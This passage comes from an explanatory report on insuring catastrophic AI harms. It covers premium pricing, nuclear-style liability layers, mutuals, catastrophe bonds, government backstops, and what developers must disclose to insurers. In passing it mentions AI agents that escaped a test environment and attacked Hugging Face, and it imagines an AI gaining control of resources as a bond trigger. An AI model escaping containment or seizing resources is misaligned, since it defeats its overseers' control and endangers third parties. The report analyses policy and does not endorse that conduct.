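A real insurer would fall between the two. Hurricanes and AI catastrophes are largely unrelated, so the same capital can partly support both kinds of policy. The earlier example, a $3 million premium for a $500 million limit, assumed a great deal of pooling. After the expected loss of $500,000, the premium left $2.5 million for everything else, which at 8% would pay for about $31 million of capital. An insurer that had to hold the full $500 million would have to charge at least $40.5 million.

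The high price also makes the policy unattractive to a developer that could pay for a disaster itself. At a 1% chance of disaster, the developer would pay $180 million a year to insure against an expected loss of $20 million. Anthropic could easily afford this but might not think the policy is worth it. A judgment-proof developer also has little reason to buy it.

### How much cover could private insurers provide?

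Trout bases his estimates of what insurers would offer partly on conversations with them. If the law required the leading developers to carry catastrophe cover of up to a few hundred million dollars, he thinks a few large insurers might sell it for 6% to 10% of the limit. If the required cover were much above $500 million, he expects that developers probably could not find enough insurers willing to sell it.

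Trout favours a law that would require the leading developers to carry about $2 billion or more in cover, and his employer, the AI insurer AIUC, could benefit from such a law. He says he completed the research before joining AIUC and that the company did not fund it. A bigger weakness is that he does not say how many insurers he spoke to or exactly what they would have covered.

The 9% in the worked example lies within Trout's range, but this is weak confirmation because the example assumes an 8% cost of capital. Insurers might also quote 9% because they think a loss is quite likely, or because they want extra money for a risk they don't understand, and we can't tell which from the price alone. At Trout's rates, the $300 million of cover that OpenAI reportedly obtained would cost $18 million to $30 million a year if it included catastrophes.

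Trout also estimates that private insurers could provide at most about $20 billion for any one company. The largest single policies he found, for airlines and nuclear operators, have limits in the low billions. Some companies hold several such policies, which together may reach the low tens of billions.

This ceiling is 40 times the $500 million at which he expects the market for catastrophic AI cover to run into trouble. The higher figure comes from industries that insurers have known for decades, so the two are consistent. The $5 billion blackout award falls between them, so private insurers have covered single companies for that much, but they are unlikely to cover an AI developer for it soon.

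Even $20 billion is less than a fifth of the cash that Anthropic held in June 2026. Trout expects insurance to be useful for the richest developers mainly because an insurer with billions at stake would inspect them and insist on precautions. For smaller developers, insurance could also determine whether victims receive full compensation.

### Can insurers tell a careful developer from a careless one?

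Inspections improve pricing only if insurers can judge the findings. Daniel Schwarcz, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, and Josephine Wolff, who studies cybersecurity policy at Tufts University, doubt that insurers can, citing mainly the history of cyber insurance.

In 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security gathered experts to discuss how to expand the cyber insurance market. The government hoped that insurers would use claims data to learn which security measures worked, then offer discounts to companies that adopted them. But companies did not report many incidents, and attackers changed their methods, so past claims were a poor guide to future ones.

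Insurers also struggled to check how secure a customer was. They relied on long questionnaires, and a company could truthfully answer that it used multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides the password) even if it had forgotten to turn it on for some old accounts. According to Schwarcz and Wolff, most insurers ended up basing premiums on a company's revenue and industry. This may keep the insurers solvent, but companies learn that better security will not lower their premiums.

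Schwarcz and Wolff expect the same to happen with AI, or worse. Testing an AI system requires expertise that most insurers lack, and insurers competing for customers in a growing market will be reluctant to pay for it. Even developers do not agree on how to make their systems secure. Schwarcz and Wolff conclude that governments should require audits, tests and reports of harm instead of waiting for insurers to improve safety.

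Trout accepts that insurers will find it hard to price the risk of a particular developer, but argues that coarse prices can still help. He distinguishes care (how safely a company does something) from activity (how much of it the company does). A car insurer that charges by the mile but knows nothing about how its customers drive still gives them a reason to drive less. Similarly, a premium that rises with the scale of deployment would make a developer pay today for some of the harm it might cause later. Trout thinks this would help slow a race in which developers deploy too much, too fast.

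The worked example suggests that the effect would be small for catastrophes. If a developer doubled its deployment and this doubled the chance of a full loss from 1% to 2%, its premium would rise from $180 million to $200 million. A large developer would probably pay the extra $20 million for twice as many users.

The scale of deployment is also a poor guide to some catastrophic risks. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face had escaped from a test environment, so a premium based on OpenAI's number of customers would not have reflected that danger.

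Trout's other argument is stronger. An insurer that cannot calculate the right discount for a precaution can still refuse to sell a policy without it. Cyber insurers now commonly require multi-factor authentication, and Trout says they have begun scanning their customers' systems continuously instead of relying only on annual questionnaires. An AI insurer could similarly insist on certain safeguards before a developer releases a model. This would influence developers that need the policy, but those that can do without insurance could ignore the demand.

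### How insurers priced earlier catastrophes

Trout examines how insurers coped with cyberattacks, pandemics, nuclear accidents and terrorism. He concludes that insurers price catastrophes fairly well when they know they are covering them, even if the probabilities are very uncertain, and fail badly when they have not recognised the risk. This pattern is plausible, but it rests on only four kinds of risk, and it is easier to judge which risks insurers had recognised after the losses are known.

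Cyber insurance has a good record on the surface. Insurers judge a line of business by its loss ratio, which is claims divided by premiums, and Trout gives 40% to 60% as a typical target. In 2017, the year of the NotPetya and WannaCry attacks, the ratio for American cyber insurance was only 32.4%. The CrowdStrike outage of 2024 caused $400 million to $1.5 billion in insured losses, but early reports found no large increase in premiums afterwards.

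These figures make the insurers look somewhat better than they should. Trout himself notes that extensive exclusions and low limits for catastrophes helped keep the business profitable. The 2017 ratio also leaves out NotPetya claims that companies made under other kinds of policy.

Cyber insurers suffered unexpectedly high losses around 2020 and raised their premiums sharply. Trout attributes the losses to a failure to foresee the pandemic, which moved people to poorly secured home networks and gave criminals new opportunities. Schwarcz and Wolff blame a spike in 2019 and 2020 in ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment.

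The disagreement matters because insurers already knew about ransomware, since WannaCry was a ransomware attack. If Schwarcz and Wolff are right, insurers badly mispriced a risk they had recognised, which they rarely do according to Trout. Trout points out that loss ratios later returned to their earlier level, but this doesn't settle the question, because higher premiums would have lowered them whatever had raised them.

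The pandemic is a cleaner comparison because it hit different kinds of insurers at the same time. Life insurers had long included epidemics in their models, partly because regulators required it, and came through fairly well. Insurers that covered businesses for lost income had not foreseen long lockdowns and took heavy losses. Many believed their policies excluded pandemics, until courts ruled against them. Insurers that now assume their older policies don't cover AI could be making the same mistake.

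Nuclear power is Trout's strongest example. In the industry's early years, insurers would not offer affordable cover, and utilities would not build plants without it. In 1957 Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which clarified who was liable, required operators to carry insurance and promised government help with losses above a certain level. Insurers responded by forming a pool, now called American Nuclear Insurers.

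A 1981 study inferred from premiums that insurers expected about one serious reactor accident in every 400 years of reactor operation. The latest government report at the time had estimated one in every 20,000 years. In 1992, a study of actual accidents found that the insurers had been closer.

This is impressive given how little data they had. However, premiums also reflect capital costs and caution. In the worked example, dividing the $180 million premium by the $2 billion limit would suggest a 9% chance of a loss, although the insurer estimated 1%. If the 1981 study did not fully correct for this, some of the insurers' apparent foresight may have been a result of high prices.

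American Nuclear Insurers also sends engineers to inspect each plant and adds surcharges for the weaknesses they find. Schwarcz and Wolff doubt that AI insurers can do the same. The nuclear insurer's ratings correlate with the regulator's own reports and with a safety index that the industry usually keeps private, which is good evidence that a specialised insurer can tell safer companies from riskier ones. But the pool has a monopoly, so no competitor can undercut it by skipping the inspections, and a reactor changes far less from year to year than a developer's models do.

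Accurate pricing has not led to much higher coverage limits, either. After adjusting for inflation, the maximum American Nuclear Insurers will pay is not much higher than it was in 1957. Insurers may therefore not offer AI developers far larger policies, even once insurers understand the technology.

Terrorism insurance shows how quickly a market can disappear. Before September 2001, American insurers usually included terrorism in commercial policies at no extra charge. Earlier attacks had cost hundreds of millions of dollars, but insurers had not reconsidered this practice or thought seriously about how large a loss could be. The attacks of September 11 cost them $32.5 billion. Many insurers then excluded terrorism or charged far more to cover it. Chicago's O'Hare Airport had to pay more than 275 times as much for each dollar of cover. Construction projects stalled until the government stepped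 in, because lenders required insurance that nobody would sell at a reasonable price.

Silent AI cover resembles terrorism cover before 2001, and insurers could withdraw it just as suddenly after a first large loss. A $2 billion policy written specifically for catastrophic AI harm would be more like nuclear insurance. The insurer would know what it was covering and could charge enough to stay in business, but it would need far more capital than any AI insurer has yet committed to a single developer.

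## Who could carry the losses that insurers refuse?

At present a developer pays for whatever its insurance does not cover until its money runs out, and the victims bear the rest. Several proposals would bring in other payers, such as rival developers, investors or taxpayers. Most borrow from nuclear power, where US law has divided catastrophic losses since 1957.

### How nuclear power does it

The Price-Anderson Act arranges the cost of a reactor accident in layers, and nobody in a higher layer pays until the layer below has run out. The amounts below come from the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. (The NRC, or Nuclear Regulatory Commission, licenses American reactors.)

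| Layer | Who pays | How much |
|---|---|---|
| First | American Nuclear Insurers | $500 million per site |
| Second | The owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme | Up to about $158 million per reactor, or $15 billion in total |
| Surcharge | The same owners | Up to about $7.9 million per reactor, or $750 million in total |
| Beyond that | Nobody, unless Congress votes for disaster relief | No fixed amount |

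American Nuclear Insurers, the pool that inspects each plant, charged an average of $1.1 million in 2025 for a site with one reactor. That is about 0.2% of the $500 million limit, compared with the 6% to 10% that Trout expects for catastrophic AI cover. American Nuclear Insurers applies the limit to the site's whole lifetime, not to each accident.

Reactor owners, not insurance companies, fund the second layer of nuclear liability coverage, which the Congressional Research Service (2025) describes as a self-insurance system for the industry. After an accident, the owners pay an equal amount for every large reactor, including reactors that have never had a problem. These payments are called retrospective premiums because they are due only after the loss.

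Suppose the $5 billion award in the blackout example had followed a reactor accident instead. American Nuclear Insurers would pay the first $500 million. Reactor owners would pay the other $4.5 billion through a second layer of coverage, at about $47 million per reactor. Federal regulations cap each reactor's payment at about $24.7 million a year, so the owners would take two years to pay. Collecting the whole second layer would take more than six years. A federal court would also have to approve a plan for which claims to pay first, because the award exceeds 15% of the fund.

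To reduce the risk of non-payment, the regulations require owners to show every year that they could pay, for instance with a letter of credit or government securities held in escrow. If an owner defaults, the NRC can pay on the owner's behalf, claim the owner's property as security for the debt and eventually terminate the owner's licence.

The Act caps the owners' liability at roughly $16 billion. Above that, Congress has promised only to consider whether further relief is necessary. The central exchange in the Act is that owners get this cap and victims get a fund that does not depend on the finances of the company that had the accident.

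The exchange worked well after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. Insurance adjusters advanced living expenses to evacuated families and later reimbursed more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages. The insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, although the last lawsuit did not end until 2003. They had $140 million available at the time, so the accident did not test the second layer of coverage.

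### Five developers instead of 95 reactors

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) sketches a version for AI. Its many contributors include staff of Anthropic, OpenAI, several insurers and Trout's employer, AIUC, though they do not all endorse every claim. According to CSIS, the sketch has about $500 million of private cover below an industry-funded pool in the low tens of billions. CSIS favours the same structure, with the federal government behind both layers.

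The industry pool is the difficult part. If it held $20 billion and five developers contributed equally, each would owe up to $4 billion, about 25 times what a reactor owner owes per reactor. Anthropic could pay that from its cash. A smaller developer might go bankrupt because of a rival's accident, leaving the others to pay its share. An accident bad enough to trigger the payments could also cut every developer's revenue at once.

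Reactors are also much more alike than AI developers are. A reactor stays in one place, changes slowly and cannot run without a licence. Thieves can copy an AI model, and some developers publish theirs for anyone to download. The United States does not license AI developers, so no regulator could shut down a company that refused to pay.

Equal shares would also give each developer less reason to take care. With five contributors, the company that caused a disaster would pay only a fifth of the cost in the second layer. But each company would have a strong reason to monitor the other four. The nuclear industry has made good use of that incentive, but it has also had a regulator with the power to close plants.

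### Strict liability with a ceiling

Trout proposed in 2024 that AI developers get a deal similar to the nuclear one for "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause or easily could have caused a catastrophic loss. A statute could define these events by the amount of damage, the type of technical failure, or the target, such as critical infrastructure. The blackout would almost certainly qualify.

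The developer would be strictly liable for such an event. Its liability would also be exclusive, so victims could not sue the cloud provider or the company that deployed the model. The law would cap what the developer owed and require it to carry insurance. The insurer would pay first, and the developer would pay the rest up to the cap. Trout expects government reinsurance or indemnities to cover losses that insurers cannot.

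Exclusive liability would cut the number of lawsuits and let insurers concentrate their capital on one policyholder. Without it, they might have to reserve some capital for claims against the cloud provider over the same blackout. But other companies would lose a reason to be careful. If the criminals had gained access through a reseller that skipped its identity checks, the reseller would owe the victims nothing. Trout answers that developers can usually prevent harm most cheaply, and he cites research suggesting that companies using a model can do less to prevent harm as the model becomes more autonomous.

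Trout argues that a cap on damages need not make developers less careful, because bankruptcy already limits what they can lose. In his view, a cap well above their own assets, backed by compulsory insurance, would raise the amount at stake. He suggests that a cap much higher than something like $200 billion would not make developers any safer and would only make them do less. His argument is theoretical, and he offers no measurement to support the figure.

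The argument has since become harder to apply because developers have grown richer. Anthropic held more than $130 billion in cash and short-term investments in June 2026, so a cap well above its assets would have to be far more than $130 billion. Private insurers could cover only a tiny part of that, since Trout himself expects the market to fail if developers need much more than $500 million of catastrophe cover. If the cap were $200 billion, most of the money available to pay claims up to that limit would be Anthropic's own.

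Trout gives another reason to make insurance compulsory, which also applies to rich developers. The companies that lead AI development are likely to be the ones that most underestimate the danger, because more cautious companies hold back. He calls this a form of the winner's curse, after the bidder who wins an auction by overestimating what the prize is worth. An insurance premium makes an overconfident company pay today for a disaster it does not expect. This works only if the premium is large and the insurer does not share the company's optimism.

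### A compulsory $2 billion policy

The mandate Trout designed in 2025 is more detailed and more modest. It would apply only to the few frontier developers and to named catastrophic risks. These developers would need cover of about $2 billion or more, and the policy could not exclude attacks on infrastructure, biological weapons or the other disasters that insurers usually leave out. The insurer would need a high financial strength rating, such as an A from AM Best.

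He contrasts this with a law requiring many AI companies to hold about $100 million of general cover. He predicts that insurers would compete for that business but exclude catastrophes wherever the law allowed and make little effort to model the risk in advance.

Trout would bar developers from insuring themselves through a captive, because he expects that the richest would otherwise do so and avoid any outside scrutiny, leaving smaller rivals with nobody to insure them. But he expects ordinary insurers to refuse limits this high, so a law that only banned captives might halt AI development. He therefore wants the government to encourage developers to form a mutual and to threaten them with a compulsory pool if they don't.

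A mutual is an insurance company that its policyholders own. In *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, Trout and AIUC co-founders Dattani and Kvist cite a fire insurance mutual that Benjamin Franklin founded in Philadelphia in 1752, which encouraged people to build in brick. A mutual for frontier developers might have only five members to share losses, whereas Franklin's company could spread them across a whole city of houses.

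Even five members could save a lot of money if their risks were independent. Under the earlier assumptions, each developer has a 1% yearly chance of a $2 billion loss, and investors want 8% a year on their capital. A developer insured alone would pay at least $180 million a year. With five members, two losses in the same year would happen less than once in 1,000 years, so the mutual could hold $2 billion instead of $10 billion. Expected losses of $100 million and capital costs of $160 million would come to $52 million a year per member.

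But the saving depends on the members' losses being independent, which is doubtful when rival models gain the same abilities within months of each other. If criminals could use all five models in the same year, the mutual would need the full $10 billion to be safe, and each member's premium would go back up to $180 million.

In the blackout, the mutual would pay the first $2 billion of the $5 billion award. If each member had put in $400 million, the developer's rivals would have supplied $1.6 billion of that. The developer would owe the other $3 billion, which is exactly what it had in assets in the original example. Its victims would therefore receive the whole award, but the developer would have nothing left. The mutual would also be empty, and the surviving members would have to refill it quickly or break the law by operating without cover.

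Members with so much at stake in one another's behaviour would want to inspect each other. Nuclear operators already do this. They own a mutual, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which covers damage at the plants themselves. It requires them to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects plants and spreads good practice. INPO once went to a utility's board and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission with warnings the utility had ignored, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

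Peer inspection is riskier for AI developers than for nuclear utilities. An inspector would need to see unreleased models, security arrangements and failed tests, which rivals would also want to see. Nuclear utilities have secrets too, but a plant rarely loses customers because another has a better safety procedure. Trout suggests that developers could lend engineers to the mutual, as nuclear companies do with INPO. Those engineers would bring expertise, but they would later return to competitors of the companies they had inspected. Permanent staff with strict duties of confidentiality would be safer, but the mutual would have to hire them from the same small group of experts.

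The alternative is a joint underwriting association, a pool through which several insurers together cover a risk that the ordinary market avoids. American Nuclear Insurers began as one. Trout proposes threatening to compel insurers to form such a pool, which would charge developers more than a mutual would. The insurers' capital would pay the first $2 billion, and the developer would again owe the rest. Insurers could be compelled to offer a policy without knowing what the risk is. If they charged too little, their shareholders, or customers buying other kinds of insurance, might pay for the mistake.

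Either arrangement would probably create a monopoly. Trout mostly welcomes this, because competing insurers have little reason to pay for safety research that also benefits their rivals. But he warns that if developers are liable only for negligence, a monopoly insurer could save money by keeping industry standards low, since courts judge negligence partly by those standards. It might even oppose a safety improvement at one developer because the improvement would make the others look careless. This is one reason he prefers strict liability.

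### Selling the risk to investors

Catastrophe bonds move losses to investors who put up the money in advance. Insurers have long used them for hurricanes and earthquakes. *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (Reti and Weil, AI Frontiers, 2026) proposes using them for AI.

The developer sets up a separate legal entity to issue the bond and hold the investors' money in safe assets. Each year the developer pays the investors a coupon, which works like an insurance premium. If no catastrophe happens, the investors get their money back at the end of the bond's term. If an event meets the bond's definition of a catastrophe, known as the trigger, some or all of their money helps pay for the damage.

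Reti and Weil assume that investors would lose 2% of their money in an average year. They set the coupon at this expected loss plus four to six times that loss, which gives 10% to 14%. Natural disaster bonds have usually used a multiple of two to five, with higher multiples for risks that are new or hard to model.

For example, on a one-year bond for $400 million with a 12% coupon, the developer would pay $48 million, and an investor who put in $10 million would receive $1.2 million of it. (For simplicity, this example has the trigger release all the money and leaves out interest on the safe assets.) If there were no catastrophe, the investor would finish with $11.2 million. If there were one, the investor would lose the $10 million but keep the coupon, for a net loss of $8.8 million.

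If the chance of a trigger is 2%, the investor gains $1 million on average. At 5% the average gain falls to $700,000, and at 12% it is zero. Investors therefore don't need a precise probability to buy the bond, but they need to be fairly sure the probability is well below 12%.

The bond may not be cheaper for the developer than insurance. On the assumptions used earlier, an insurer that held the full limit in capital and put the chance of a loss at 2% would have to charge at least 10%. Investors might accept a lower return if each took only a small share of the risk alongside many unrelated investments. The bond's clearer advantage is that the money is set aside before a catastrophe happens.

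But bonds would provide limited coverage. In the blackout, the bond would pay $400 million, or 8% of the award. The investors would owe nothing more, so the developer would have to cover the other $4.6 billion from insurance or its own assets. Reti and Weil estimate that five large developers, each paying $10 million a year, could together support $350 million to $500 million of coverage at first. They think the market could reach $3 billion to $5 billion within years, helped by legal mandates and growing investor confidence.

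Everything depends on whether somebody can verify the trigger. Reti and Weil discuss three kinds:

- A court judgment would settle whether the developer was liable, but victims and investors could wait years for it.
- A measurable event would allow faster payment. Their example is an AI system gaining control of resources above a set threshold, which might happen without hurting anyone.
- A total for AI losses across the whole industry would avoid arguments over which company was responsible. It would also spread the cost of one developer's failure over all of them.

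In the blackout, the grid operator could confirm within hours that the power was out, but proving that a particular model had written the attack code would be much harder. The best evidence might be in the developer's records, and the developer would have mixed motives about handing it over, because it could release $400 million from the bond but also help the families win $5 billion. An independent investigator's right to see those records would need to be in place before the bond went on sale.

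Reti and Weil suggest combining the first two triggers, so that a measurable event would move the money into escrow and a court would decide whether to release it. That would stop the money from disappearing, but the victims would still have to wait.

The proposal would also tie each developer's coupon to an independent index of its safety practices, using methods from evaluators such as METR. A developer with poor practices would pay more. The index does not exist yet, and the proposal's 2% figure is an assumption. Hedge funds are more willing than insurers to take unusual risks, but they have no better record of AI catastrophes to study.

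Reti and Weil argue that weak demand for the bonds would be informative, because it might mean that the risk is higher than developers assume. It could also mean that investors don't understand the trigger or dislike the timing of the losses. A hurricane has little effect on most shares, but an AI catastrophe would probably hit technology shares at the same time as the bond. Some funds could offset this by betting against those shares, but the cost would presumably push up the coupon they wanted.

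### The government as the last payer

Taxpayers may already be carrying part of the risk, whatever the law says. Trout (2024) argues in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* that governments cannot credibly promise to refuse help after a major disaster. They can therefore either set the terms of that help in advance or improvise them afterwards, and improvising could be expensive. Trout and colleagues warn that an AI catastrophe that did $100 billion in direct damage could cost the economy several trillion dollars if it caused a slowdown and insurers suddenly withdrew.

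The usual American model is the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, or TRIA, which Congress passed in 2002 after insurers began to exclude terrorism. Under the version renewed in 2019, each insurer first pays losses up to 20% of its previous year's premiums in the relevant lines. The government then pays 80% of the rest, and the insurer pays the other 20%. Once insured losses reach $100 billion in a year, neither has to pay more. The government charges nothing in advance, but it can recover some of what it spends later through a surcharge on policyholders.

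The US federal backstop for terrorism insurance has kept cover on sale, but the market still depends on it. When the backstop lapsed briefly in December 2014, exclusions that insurers had already filed with state regulators took effect automatically, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Senators McCormick, Smith, Tillis and Gallego Introduce Bipartisan Legislation*. It will expire at the end of 2027 unless Congress renews it. Insurance Journal's *Bill to Extend Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop Introduced in Senate Committee* (2026) reports a bipartisan proposal to extend it for another seven years.

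TRIA would probably not cover the blackout. The Treasury secretary has to certify an event as an act of terrorism, and an attack by criminals who wanted money would be unlikely to qualify. Harm caused by an AI agent acting on its own would fit the definition even less well. Hermann's *The TRIA Challenge Revisited* questions whether the certification rules could work even for a catastrophic act of cyberterrorism. The think tank FDD (2026) told the Treasury that the programme was not designed for cyber risk and called for a separate federal scheme to reinsure it.

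Calls for a government backstop for AI itself also grew in 2026. The Wall Street Journal report carried by the Hindustan Times says that some industry officials want one. CSIS recommends that Congress prepare one but collect data on AI incidents before fixing its size. Congress would also have to define the event that triggers the backstop and name an official to certify that it has occurred. CSIS points to a dispute over whether the NotPetya cyberattack, which caused $1.4 billion in losses at the drug company Merck, counted as an act of war. The parties settled more than six years after the attack.

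CSIS suggests that the law should specify a category of "foundation model failure", but this would be difficult to define. In the blackout, the model did exactly what the criminals asked, so a lawyer for the government could argue that the developer's safeguards had failed and the model had not.

Even if the backstop never pays out, a developer that expects taxpayers to absorb the worst losses has less reason to prevent them, and its investors have less reason to ask questions. CSIS says the backstop would cost nothing if private insurers turn out to be able to manage AI risk, because it would never pay out. That argument leaves out the effect on incentives, though CSIS is aware of the danger and notes that Trout and colleagues cite evidence of moral hazard under TRIA. It proposes making developers and insurers pay large amounts before the government pays anything. This preserves their reasons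 to prevent a $5 billion disaster, but gives them little added reason to limit a disaster to $50 billion rather than $500 billion.

Mondaq's *AI Regulation In Insurance* reports that some people in government and industry oppose a liability shield for AI developers for the same reason, since the fear of liability makes companies manage their risks. A backstop differs from a shield because it can pay victims without reducing what the developer owes. But a backstop combined with a cap on liability, as in the nuclear scheme, would be open to much the same objection.

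Trout proposes that the government indemnify developers for losses too large to insure. To deal with moral hazard, it would charge each developer a fee for every large training run, based on the computing power used and the estimated risk. He criticises the fee that nuclear operators once paid the government, which was based only on a plant's maximum power output and so gave them no financial reason to run it more safely after building it. He also criticises compensation funds that rely on flat taxes, such as the American fund for oil spills, which collects a fixed amount per barrel.

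The estimates would come from a regular survey of experts, including some who work for the developers. To encourage honest answers, Trout would use a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Respondents give their own estimate and predict what others will say, and the method rewards answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted. For example, if respondents expected 20% of the group to choose "1 in 100" and 30% did, those who chose it would earn a bonus. In theory, each respondent does best by answering honestly, as long as most of the others do too.

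Developers would still want to understate the risk to lower their fees. Trout suggests ignoring a developer's answers when setting that developer's fee, fining companies that collude, and ensuring most respondents are independent. He would spend some of the revenue on safety research that developers also chose to fund, and give the programme an expiry date so that it does not outlive its purpose.

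The method is attractive because a developer could reveal how dangerous it thinks its models are without handing over the technical details. Trout acknowledges that it needs more testing. It also rewards honesty rather than accuracy, so the government would still charge the wrong fee if the experts answered truthfully but all shared a mistaken view of the risk.

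## What do safety evaluations tell an insurer?

An insurer that wants to know how dangerous a developer's models are can start with the developer's own tests. Some of the results are public, but the insurer has to ask for the rest or rely on the developer's legal duty to disclose them.

### What developers publish

Leading developers normally publish a system card when they release a model. The card describes the model's abilities, the tests the developer ran and the safeguards it added. An underwriter can find the main results there, but rarely the detailed logs, and the developer has traditionally decided what to include.

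California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026 and places its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. For each new frontier model, these developers must publish a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk, including the results and the role of outside evaluators, though the Act does not require an outside audit. They may redact details to protect trade secrets or public safety, but they must keep the full version for five years. An insurer therefore sees a summary, while the developer holds a fuller document that a court could later order it to produce.

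New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. The office that will oversee these developers is part of the Department of Financial Services, which also regulates New York's insurance companies. Sharing a regulator does not in itself give insurers access to the incident reports.

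The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and to report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, and the Act's timetable allowed the European Commission to fine developers from August 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed a code of practice under which they send the EU's AI Office a detailed report on each of these models. The code also expects outside evaluators to test the models, with some exceptions. But the AI Office must keep the detailed reports confidential, and the public gets at most a summary.

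### What insurers ask for

Underwriters now ask AI companies for evaluation results, model cards (similar to system cards but shorter) and records of human supervision, according to *When AI quietly breaks things, who pays?* (2026), a Help Net Security interview with David Halbreich, a lawyer for policyholders. Some insurers also commission tests. The Wall Street Journal report carried by the Hindustan Times describes policies that insurers price by simulating how often a system makes errors, a kind of audit.

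The person who fills in the application may not know what every team is building. Halbreich advises risk managers to start asking several months before renewal, and to ask about products that teams expect to test or release during the next policy period. He also notes that a risk manager can more easily confirm that a company has a rule than that people follow it, and suggests confirming only what the manager personally knows.

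That advice is sensible for a policyholder, but it could give the insurer the same kind of true but misleading answer that cyber insurers received about multi-factor authentication. A developer could truthfully say that its policy is to test every model for dangerous capabilities before release, and omit that one team had skipped the test.

### The duty to disclose

The law that governs the policy determines what a developer must tell an insurer without being asked. In the United States the rules vary by state, but outside marine insurance a buyer generally has to answer questions truthfully and doesn't have to volunteer other facts, unless it is hiding them fraudulently.

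English law requires more disclosure. This could matter to AI developers because several specialist AI insurers work through Lloyd's of London, although American law may still govern a policy sold there to an American company. The *Insurance Act 2015* requires a business to make a "fair presentation of the risk" before the contract begins. The business must disclose every material circumstance that it knows or ought to know, or at least enough to alert a prudent insurer that it should ask more questions. A circumstance is material if it would influence a prudent insurer's decision about whether to take the risk and on what terms.

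A test in which a model brought down a simulated power grid would almost certainly be material. The developer must also present the risk in a reasonably clear and accessible way, so it probably couldn't meet the duty by including that test somewhere in 50,000 pages of logs. The Act's examples of what may be material include any particular concern that led the buyer to seek insurance. If a developer wanted a larger policy because an evaluation had frightened its managers, it might have to disclose that concern.

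For the purposes of disclosure, a company knows only what its senior managers and the people who arrange its insurance know, and the engineers who run evaluations are often in neither group. But the company also ought to know whatever a reasonable search would reveal. That search covers relevant information held by other people, possibly including an outside evaluator. A risk manager therefore can't avoid the duty of disclosure by not asking the engineers what they found.

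The Act treats managers as knowing something if they suspected it and would have known it had they not deliberately avoided checking. This rule could cover a developer that cancelled a test of attacks on power grids because it feared the result. It probably would not cover a developer that never thought of running the test, because the duty to search covers only information that is already available. The insurer would also have to show what the cancelled test would have found, perhaps years later and for a model no longer in use.

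Unless the insurer asks, the buyer does not have to disclose common knowledge, anything that reduces the risk, or anything that an insurer in that line of business would reasonably be expected to know. A developer could argue that the last category includes its published system cards. An insurer that sells AI policies without reading those cards may therefore have little ground to complain that the developer did not disclose their contents.

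The timing of the duty creates a larger gap. The duty applies before a contract is made or changed, and the official commentary on the *Insurance Act 2015* confirms that it also applies before a renewal, but developers release new models several times a year. If a policy starts in January and a test reveals a dangerous capability in February, the developer need not tell the insurer until the next renewal unless the policy requires it. Courts are still applying the duty to new disputes, and Simmons & Simmons' *The Insurance Act 2015* (2026) reviews several decisions from 2025.

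### What happens when a developer leaves something out

Suppose English law governs the $500 million policy from the blackout example. The insurer estimated a 1 in 1,000 chance of a full loss and charged $3 million, which covered an expected loss of $500,000 and $2.5 million in other costs. The developer didn't disclose a test that would have led the insurer to raise its estimate to 1 in 100. With the same other costs, the expected loss would have been $5 million and the premium $7.5 million.

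If an insurer discovers after a blackout that the AI developer it covers failed to disclose a safety test, it has a remedy only if it can show that, had it known about the test, it would have refused the policy or sold it on different terms. What it then owes depends on the schedule to the UK's Insurance Act 2015, *Insurers' remedies for qualifying breaches*, and on why the developer left the test out.

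| What the insurer can show | What it pays | The $3 million premium |
|---|---|---|
| The developer broke the duty deliberately or recklessly | Nothing | The insurer keeps it |
| The omission was careless or innocent, but the insurer would have refused to sell the policy | Nothing | The insurer returns it |
| The omission was careless or innocent, but the insurer would have excluded cyberattacks | Nothing, because the exclusion now applies | The insurer keeps it |
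| The omission was careless or innocent, but the insurer would have charged $7.5 million | $200 million | The insurer keeps it |

In the last row, the insurer divides the premium it charged by the premium it would have charged. The result is 40%, so it pays 40% of the $500 million claim.

The victims bear most of the cost of the missing disclosure. When the policy paid in full, they received $3.5 billion, including $3 billion from the developer's assets. They would receive $3.2 billion in the last case and about $3 billion in the others. The developer is bankrupt in every case, so the threat of losing the insurance gives it less reason to be honest than it gives a company like Anthropic, which could pay the award and would have to replace the insurer's money with its own.

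American insurers can often cancel a policy from the start if the applicant gave a materially false answer. This can be easier when the policy incorporates the application, because an answer may then become a warranty, a promise that the policyholder can lose its cover for breaking.

Halbreich advises policyholders to negotiate these clauses so that a misstatement counts only if it was material and somebody knew it was false, and so that only the people responsible lose their cover. He also recommends that the policy rule out cancellation of the whole contract. These terms protect a developer from losing all its cover over an honest mistake in a long form, but they also give it less reason to check that the form is accurate.

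### Why a developer might not want a bad result in writing

A test result that shows a danger can hurt a developer in disputes with the people suing it and with its own insurer. National Law Review advises companies to treat records of their safeguards, monitoring and testing as future court exhibits, because jurors will want to see what the company did before the accident. Those records can also help the company. A developer that restricted access to its model after finding that it could attack power grids has a better defence than one that released the model despite the same finding.

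David Sacks, who is part of a new White House task force on AI, suggested that insurance could help enforce a voluntary industry agreement on controls, according to a Wall Street Journal report in the Hindustan Times. In some circumstances, he suggested, an insurer could use a safety issue reported internally under the agreement to deny directors' and officers' cover. An executive who ignored a warning might then have to pay personally for a shareholder lawsuit.

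The threat of a refused claim might make executives fix the problems that staff report, but it might also make them prefer to hear about problems by phone rather than in writing. Sacks made the suggestion in a social media post, and an insurer would still need a policy clause that allowed it to refuse the claim.

Cyber insurance offers some evidence about how companies react to this kind of risk. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) draws on interviews with more than 60 people, including lawyers, insurers, regulators and cyberattack investigators. American law lets companies keep many communications with their lawyers confidential under attorney-client privilege, and a related rule protects material they prepare for an expected lawsuit. Companies therefore often have a lawyer hire and direct the investigators after an attack.

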